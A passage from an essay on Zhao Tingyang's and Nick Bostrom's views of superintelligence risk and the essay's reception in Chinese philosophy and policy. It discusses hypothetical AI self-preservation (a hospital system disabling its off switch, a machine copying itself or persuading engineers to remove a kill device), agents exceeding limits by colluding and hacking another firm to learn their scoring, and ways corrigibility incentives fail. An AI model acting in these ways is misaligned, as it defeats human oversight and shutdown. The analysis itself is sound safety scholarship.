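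The two views also have different practical consequences. In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) reports that Bostrom wants heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with only a small group of government-approved researchers allowed to develop it. That makes sense if ability is the danger. If Zhao were right, governments could permit very powerful machines as long as nobody built one that could reflect. Yet Zhao also hopes for boundless energy so that people and superintelligence do not compete for it. Such competition could arise even if the machine hated no one, so Zhao already accepts part of Bostrom's case.

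### Teaching machines human values

Value alignment means trying to make an AI's goals and conduct fit human values or intentions. Many researchers regard it as the main protection against mistakes like the hospital system's, but it looks like what Zhao warned against in 2019. Wang and Ma depart even further from his warning. They want developers to cultivate compassion in AI as early as possible and to implant as much human wisdom and consciousness as they can. They think this would probably prevent superintelligence from exterminating or enslaving humanity.

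Zhao has a point about the material machines learn from. Developers train language models on human writing, which contains revenge, vanity and contempt for outsiders as well as kindness. A system that absorbed human values from that writing without selection would absorb all of these. People also fight over values they sincerely hold, so a machine with strong convictions about justice could be a more determined enemy than one with none.

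But understanding a value is different from holding it. A doctor can know why a patient is afraid of surgery without being afraid herself, and a machine without this kind of understanding would be worse at avoiding harm. Designers also can't leave values out altogether. An AI that refrains from injuring people has to give their safety some weight, and that weight is a human value whatever its designers call it. Zhao is also wrong to treat hostility as the only route to disaster, since the hospital system disables the switch without being hostile to anyone.

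His warning is most useful as advice about which values to teach. Concern for other people's welfare and a willingness to accept correction do not carry the same risks as a desire for status or survival. But no one can simply take the first kind of value from the human record and leave out the second, because people so often show concern for their own group by fighting another.

### Agents that go after the scoring rules

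An imagined case combines the two accounts. Suppose a company tests a large group of AI agents on how well they can break into computer systems. Each agent is supposed to work alone, but many find a way to exchange messages. Together they break into another company's system because they expect to learn there how the testers will score them.

Bostrom's account easily explains this. Knowing how the scoring works helps an agent whatever its task, so agents with different tasks would all have reason to find out. None of them has to ask whether a high score is worth having.

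Such a case is awkward for Zhao. If the agents lack self-consciousness, they are tools, and he has written that people can control any such machine, yet nobody controls these agents during the break-in. If he counts their curiosity about the scoring as reflection on rules, then his far concern can begin in a form that does not threaten human existence. He could reasonably answer that by control he means humanity's control in the long run, and that people could still find out what had happened and shut the agents down.

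The rules that interest the agents also come from the testers, not from the agents themselves. An agent would show Zhao's second function if, for instance, it worked out how to get full marks, decided that full marks were a poor goal, and set itself another.

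## Three safeguards and the essay's influence in China

An AI that had already replaced its goals might not accept new limits on them, so Zhao wants the limits in place before such a machine exists. He proposes abundant energy, a device that destroys any AI that tries to alter its own program, and a tianxia order to restrain those who build AI.

### Abundant energy

Zhao hopes for a practically boundless source of energy, such as very efficient solar power. Ding reports that the aim is to keep people and a superintelligence from having to compete for resources. The idea has merit because energy can substitute for many other resources. With enough cheap power, people can turn seawater into fresh water, grow food indoors and extract metal from ore that is too poor to mine today.

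Some things stay scarce anyway. Two users can't build on the same land, and a chip factory takes years to build however cheap its electricity is. Energy use on Earth also has a limit, because almost all the energy ends up as heat. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts. If fusion power let energy use grow by 3 percent a year, it would reach 1,200 terawatts in about 140 years, or roughly one percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The waste heat alone would then warm the planet about as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added so far. That warming would not give a machine that could run in the heat a reason to stop increasing its energy use.

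Abundant energy would remove one cause of conflict, but it would not prevent the loss of sovereignty that Zhao fears most, because a superintelligence and humanity cannot both have the final say over the same decision. Cheap electricity would also make large AI systems cheaper to train, which could bring superintelligence closer.

### A device that destroys the machine

Ding describes the device as a kind of self-destruction bomb. It follows directly from Zhao's argument about reflection, because if the danger begins when a machine rewrites its rules, that is when it should be stopped. The device also doesn't depend on the machine's goodwill.

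Designers would find it hard to decide what counts as rewriting. AI systems learn by adjusting billions of internal numbers, so a trigger that reacted to every adjustment would destroy any machine that learned. Designers could let the machine learn by having the trigger protect only a few basic rules, but learning can change what a rule means in practice. If a protected rule forbids a medical system to harm patients, and the system gradually acquires a narrower idea of who is a patient, the trigger doesn't go off because the rule's wording hasn't changed.

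A machine able to examine its rules could also discover the device. Without tampering with its own program, it could write a second one that lacked the device, or convince an engineer that the device was faulty and should be removed. Yang Qingfeng thinks a "Gödel bomb", set off when a program acts on itself, would fail. He expects that a superintelligence facing shutdown might copy itself or try to talk people out of it. He would prefer one that switched itself off on request because it took humanity as its highest purpose, and he compares this to human self-sacrifice. But this would work only while the machine kept that purpose, and a machine with that purpose would hardly need a bomb.

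Western researchers call a machine "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and they have looked for ways to remove a machine's incentive to resist. One method is to raise its score when it is switched off. The hospital system described earlier calculates a 95 percent chance of success if it keeps running and 60 percent if the engineers stop it. If its designers add 35 points to its score whenever the engineers stop it, both outcomes score 95, and it gains nothing by disabling the switch. But it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working, and a bonus of 40 points would give it an incentive to provoke a shutdown.

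Another method is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose it estimates a 60 percent chance that a plan is worth 10 to them and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth 6 minus 4, or 2, on average. If a person who knows the answer can stop the plan when it is bad, waiting is worth 6 on average, so the machine does better by leaving its off switch alone. This advantage disappears once the machine is certain that the plan is good. If it also expects the person to stop good plans by mistake sometimes, it has a reason to bypass the switch.

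These methods change the machine's incentives, whereas Zhao's device leaves them unchanged and adds a threat. A machine that was self-conscious in Zhao's sense could question the bonus or the uncertainty like any other rule. Designers might therefore do best to combine the two approaches, with good incentives for ordinary cases and a cut-off outside the program in case the machine began to revise those incentives.

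Any such device might destroy a valuable system by accident, and it rules out kinds of self-improvement that a rival may allow. Each developer therefore has a reason to leave it out, and Zhao looks for a political remedy.

### Tianxia and the race to build AI

Suppose two countries, A and B, are each building an advanced AI and must decide whether to install the device. The numbers show how good each result is for A and for B, in that order.

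| | B fits the device | B leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| A fits the device | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A leaves it out | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by leaving the device out, and the same is true of B. Both therefore leave it out and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3. A world authority could change this by imposing a penalty of more than one point on any country that leaves it out. Zhou reads Zhao's book in much this way, as an argument for using global authority to limit high-risk behaviour.

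Zhao's own standard, which he calls Confucian improvement, requires that a change benefiting anyone also benefit everyone else. The move from 1 each to 3 each meets this standard. At the 2019 debate in Berlin, recorded in *Berlin debates*, Luise Müller of the Technical University of Dresden asked what would make people keep to such an arrangement, and whether it would need a central power to punish those who didn't. Zhao replied that stable rules come from long-settled custom or from a strong authority. He trusted neither rulers nor majorities pursuing their own interests, and he thought altruism too rare to rely on. He admitted that he had no practical strategy, which leaves nobody to impose the penalty.

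Walter Pfannkuche, a philosopher at Kassel, suggested that self-interest might be enough for cooperation, since people who keep agreements win trust and cheats lose later chances to cooperate. Zhao answered that close relationships produce more than a fair bargain does, citing Chinese villagers who used to help build each other's houses and bring in each other's harvests without keeping accounts. But villagers could see who had stayed at home, which is harder with AI because a laboratory can train a model in secret. Zhao also said that such customs had been disappearing since the 1990s as capitalism spread, which is discouraging if the people who have to cooperate run competing AI companies.

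Christian Neuhäuser of Dortmund pointed out that companies make up more than two thirds of the world's 200 largest economic units, and could find no place for them in Zhao's scheme of world, state and family. Zhao conceded that he had done little work on the subject. This is a serious gap for AI, because companies build most of the leading systems.

Robin Celikates of the Free University of Berlin asked who would define the common interest of humanity, since defining it is already a political act. Zhao said that tianxia rests on political reasoning more than on ethics. In his opening remarks, he had made a more concrete proposal, which he called "smart democracy". Citizens would vote on what they want, and two committees of respected scholars, one from the sciences and one from the humanities, would decide what is feasible. The committees could then block a majority that wanted superintelligence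 whatever the consequences. But scientists disagree about superintelligence as sharply as anyone, so much would depend on who chose the committees.

Stefan Gosepath, also of the Free University, objected that a member much stronger than the rest might find it rational to dominate them for a long time. Zhao agreed about the danger and added that morality exists only where everyone is weak, and that humanity is lucky in this respect. This raises a problem for his own safeguard, because neither a superintelligence nor a country that controlled one would be weak. A tianxia order would have to stop such a machine from appearing, since it could not count on restraining one afterwards. Yet Zhao also told the meeting that tianxia would probably need AI as one of its material conditions, along with nuclear fusion, quantum technology and perhaps a digital world currency. AI may therefore be far advanced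 before the order meant to control it is possible.

Zhao insisted that he was not proposing a world state. Tianxia would be a layer above existing states, responsible for global problems such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate change, while states kept control of their domestic affairs. This division is hard to maintain for AI. The computers are on some country's territory and the engineers live under its laws, so an authority that could inspect them would be deeply involved in that country's domestic affairs.

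Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level a "singleton". It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, so the term does not imply approval. Tianxia would be a singleton if it could enforce its decisions on states, but not if it relied on their goodwill. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), which Zhu Xiaohu translated into Chinese, Bostrom looks to preventive policing and stronger global governance to stabilise a world in which new technology can wreck civilisation. Zhao is warier of such powers. He said in Berlin that he could hear the footsteps of a new despotism that would rule by technology. Still, his safeguard needs some of the same powers, and a body able to find every secret training run would be very hard to remove if it abused them.

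### Citation and influence

Ding asked whether Zhao is "the Bostrom of China", and the comparison fits their ideas, since both philosophers treat superintelligence as an existential risk and think that national governments acting separately cannot manage it. But Bostrom's book also helped to create a field of research, and Ding offered no evidence that Zhao's essay had done the same. He was more interested in refuting the belief that nobody in China discussed AI ethics. Zhou, also writing in English, reviewed the 2022 book as a contribution to Chinese philosophy and welcomed its fresh perspective, which is evidence of a specialist readership.

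In China, the Journal of Dialectics of Nature lists Zhao's 2019 paper first on its *Most Cited* page. The ranking is weak evidence of influence because the journal gives no citation counts. Three of the four papers on the page are from the January 2019 issue and the fourth is dated June 2025, so the list may partly reflect which papers the journal has put on its English site.

Other philosophers' use of Zhao's concepts shows more clearly that he has affected how people think, though only within philosophy. Yang discusses Zhao repeatedly in his 2025 article, and reports that the philosopher Wang Tian'en has made Zhao's "upgrade of existence" the core of his own account of AI. Yang himself describes three breaks in AI's development: AI turns from a tool into an agent, then becomes a source of knowledge in its own right, and finally changes what it is to exist. Unlike Zhao, who proposes a bomb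 as a safeguard, Yang suggests that people faced with superintelligence may have no choice but to trust it unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God.

Wang Shuixing (2022), a Marxist scholar at Jiangxi Normal University, cites Zhao on a subject unrelated to the fear of superintelligence. He uses Zhao's 2021 paper on smart democracy to support a hopeful picture of a society that technology helps to govern well. He takes the opposite view to Zhao on the danger to humanity, classing the end of humanity and the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence, as "counterfactual" risks. He argues that AI will end wage labour under capitalism, and that people who can create AI can also create institutions to govern it. The history of nuclear weapons is less reassuring. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, 23 years after the United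 States used the first atomic bombs, and people might not have that long to govern a superintelligence.

### Philosophers who are less alarmed

Han Shuifa (2019) of Peking University accepts that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even destroy humanity. He remains hopeful because he thinks people improve their own intellect as they invent and upgrade machines, and will consciously direct their own evolution from now on. This would help only if people improved fast enough, and a human generation takes more than twenty years, while programmers can copy or retrain a machine in days.

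Other critics doubt that machines could have purposes of their own. *基于ChatGPT的人工智能奇点论反思*, a critique of singularity theory prompted by ChatGPT, attributes the fear to confusing automatic operation with autonomy. Wang Yaqi (2026) of Shandong Second Medical University likewise regards AI as an artefact and recommends Marx's account of machinery to relieve anxiety about it. Zhao could accept much of this, but only about present machines.

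In Noema, Song Bing gives a cultural explanation for why there has been less panic about AI in China than in the West. She describes a strand of thought, rooted in Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, that does not centre on humans. Daoist stories already contain many immortals, so a digital super-being would be one more. Some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AIs as possible companions or friends. Song also notes that many Chinese philosophers don't believe that machines will surpass human intelligence. That belief doesn't depend on Daoism, and its holders would have to reconsider it if machines did surpass us.

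The comparison with immortals is comforting only if the new beings leave people alone. Zhao is closer to another theme Song describes, the tradition of self-examination, in which humans may themselves be the central problem. He goes further, claiming that all hostility comes from human desires and values.

### Law and official policy

The legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia (2026) of Zhejiang University, who does not cite Zhao, argues that "risk anxiety" should not lead China's AI legislation. He distinguishes what a system can do (能) from how well it can judge (智), and considers a system most dangerous when its power to act exceeds its judgement. He describes four stages, from weak in both to strong in both, with ability developing before judgement. He thinks the law should adjust to a system's stage and the work it does, so a medical system would face stricter requirements than one that recommends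 videos.

Zhao also accuses alarmed critics of a fallacy, because they imagine bias, unemployment, leaks of private data and superintelligence all arriving together, although a combination of events is less likely than any one of them. He is right about the probability, but a legislator has reason to prepare for many risks because any one of them could happen. If five independent harms each have a 10 percent chance, the chance of all five is one in 100,000, while the chance of at least one is about 41 percent.

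Sun treats a system's ability to check and correct itself as a sign of good judgement, but Zhao would destroy a machine that corrected itself too deeply. The two positions are compatible if the law distinguishes between a system that revises a diagnosis and one that revises the purpose of diagnosing. Sun's stages lack this distinction, so a regulator who followed them could reward a machine for moving towards the deep self-correction Zhao fears.

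Chinese officials have taken up some of the same dangers. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by experts and officials in both countries. It includes a 2024 standard on generative AI in which China's cybersecurity standards committee told service providers to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also includes a 2020 warning by Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Wasil and Durgin do not quote Zhao. Because they looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, their collection cannot show how common such worries are in China.

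The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same standards committee issued in September 2024, does list self-awareness among the ways AI might one day become uncontrollable, along with acquiring outside resources, self-replication and seeking power. In the second version, of September 2025, the committee made preventing loss of control one of the guiding principles. The wording is close to Zhao's far concern, but the Framework does not cite him, and no link between his essay and Chinese policy can be shown. The committee could have found the same ideas in the Chinese translation of Bostrom's book or in the work of Chinese computer scientists.

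The official position is further from Zhao's on world politics. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government supported discussions within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. Zhao had told the Berlin meeting that a body like the United Nations cannot do what tianxia requires, because its power is not above that of states.
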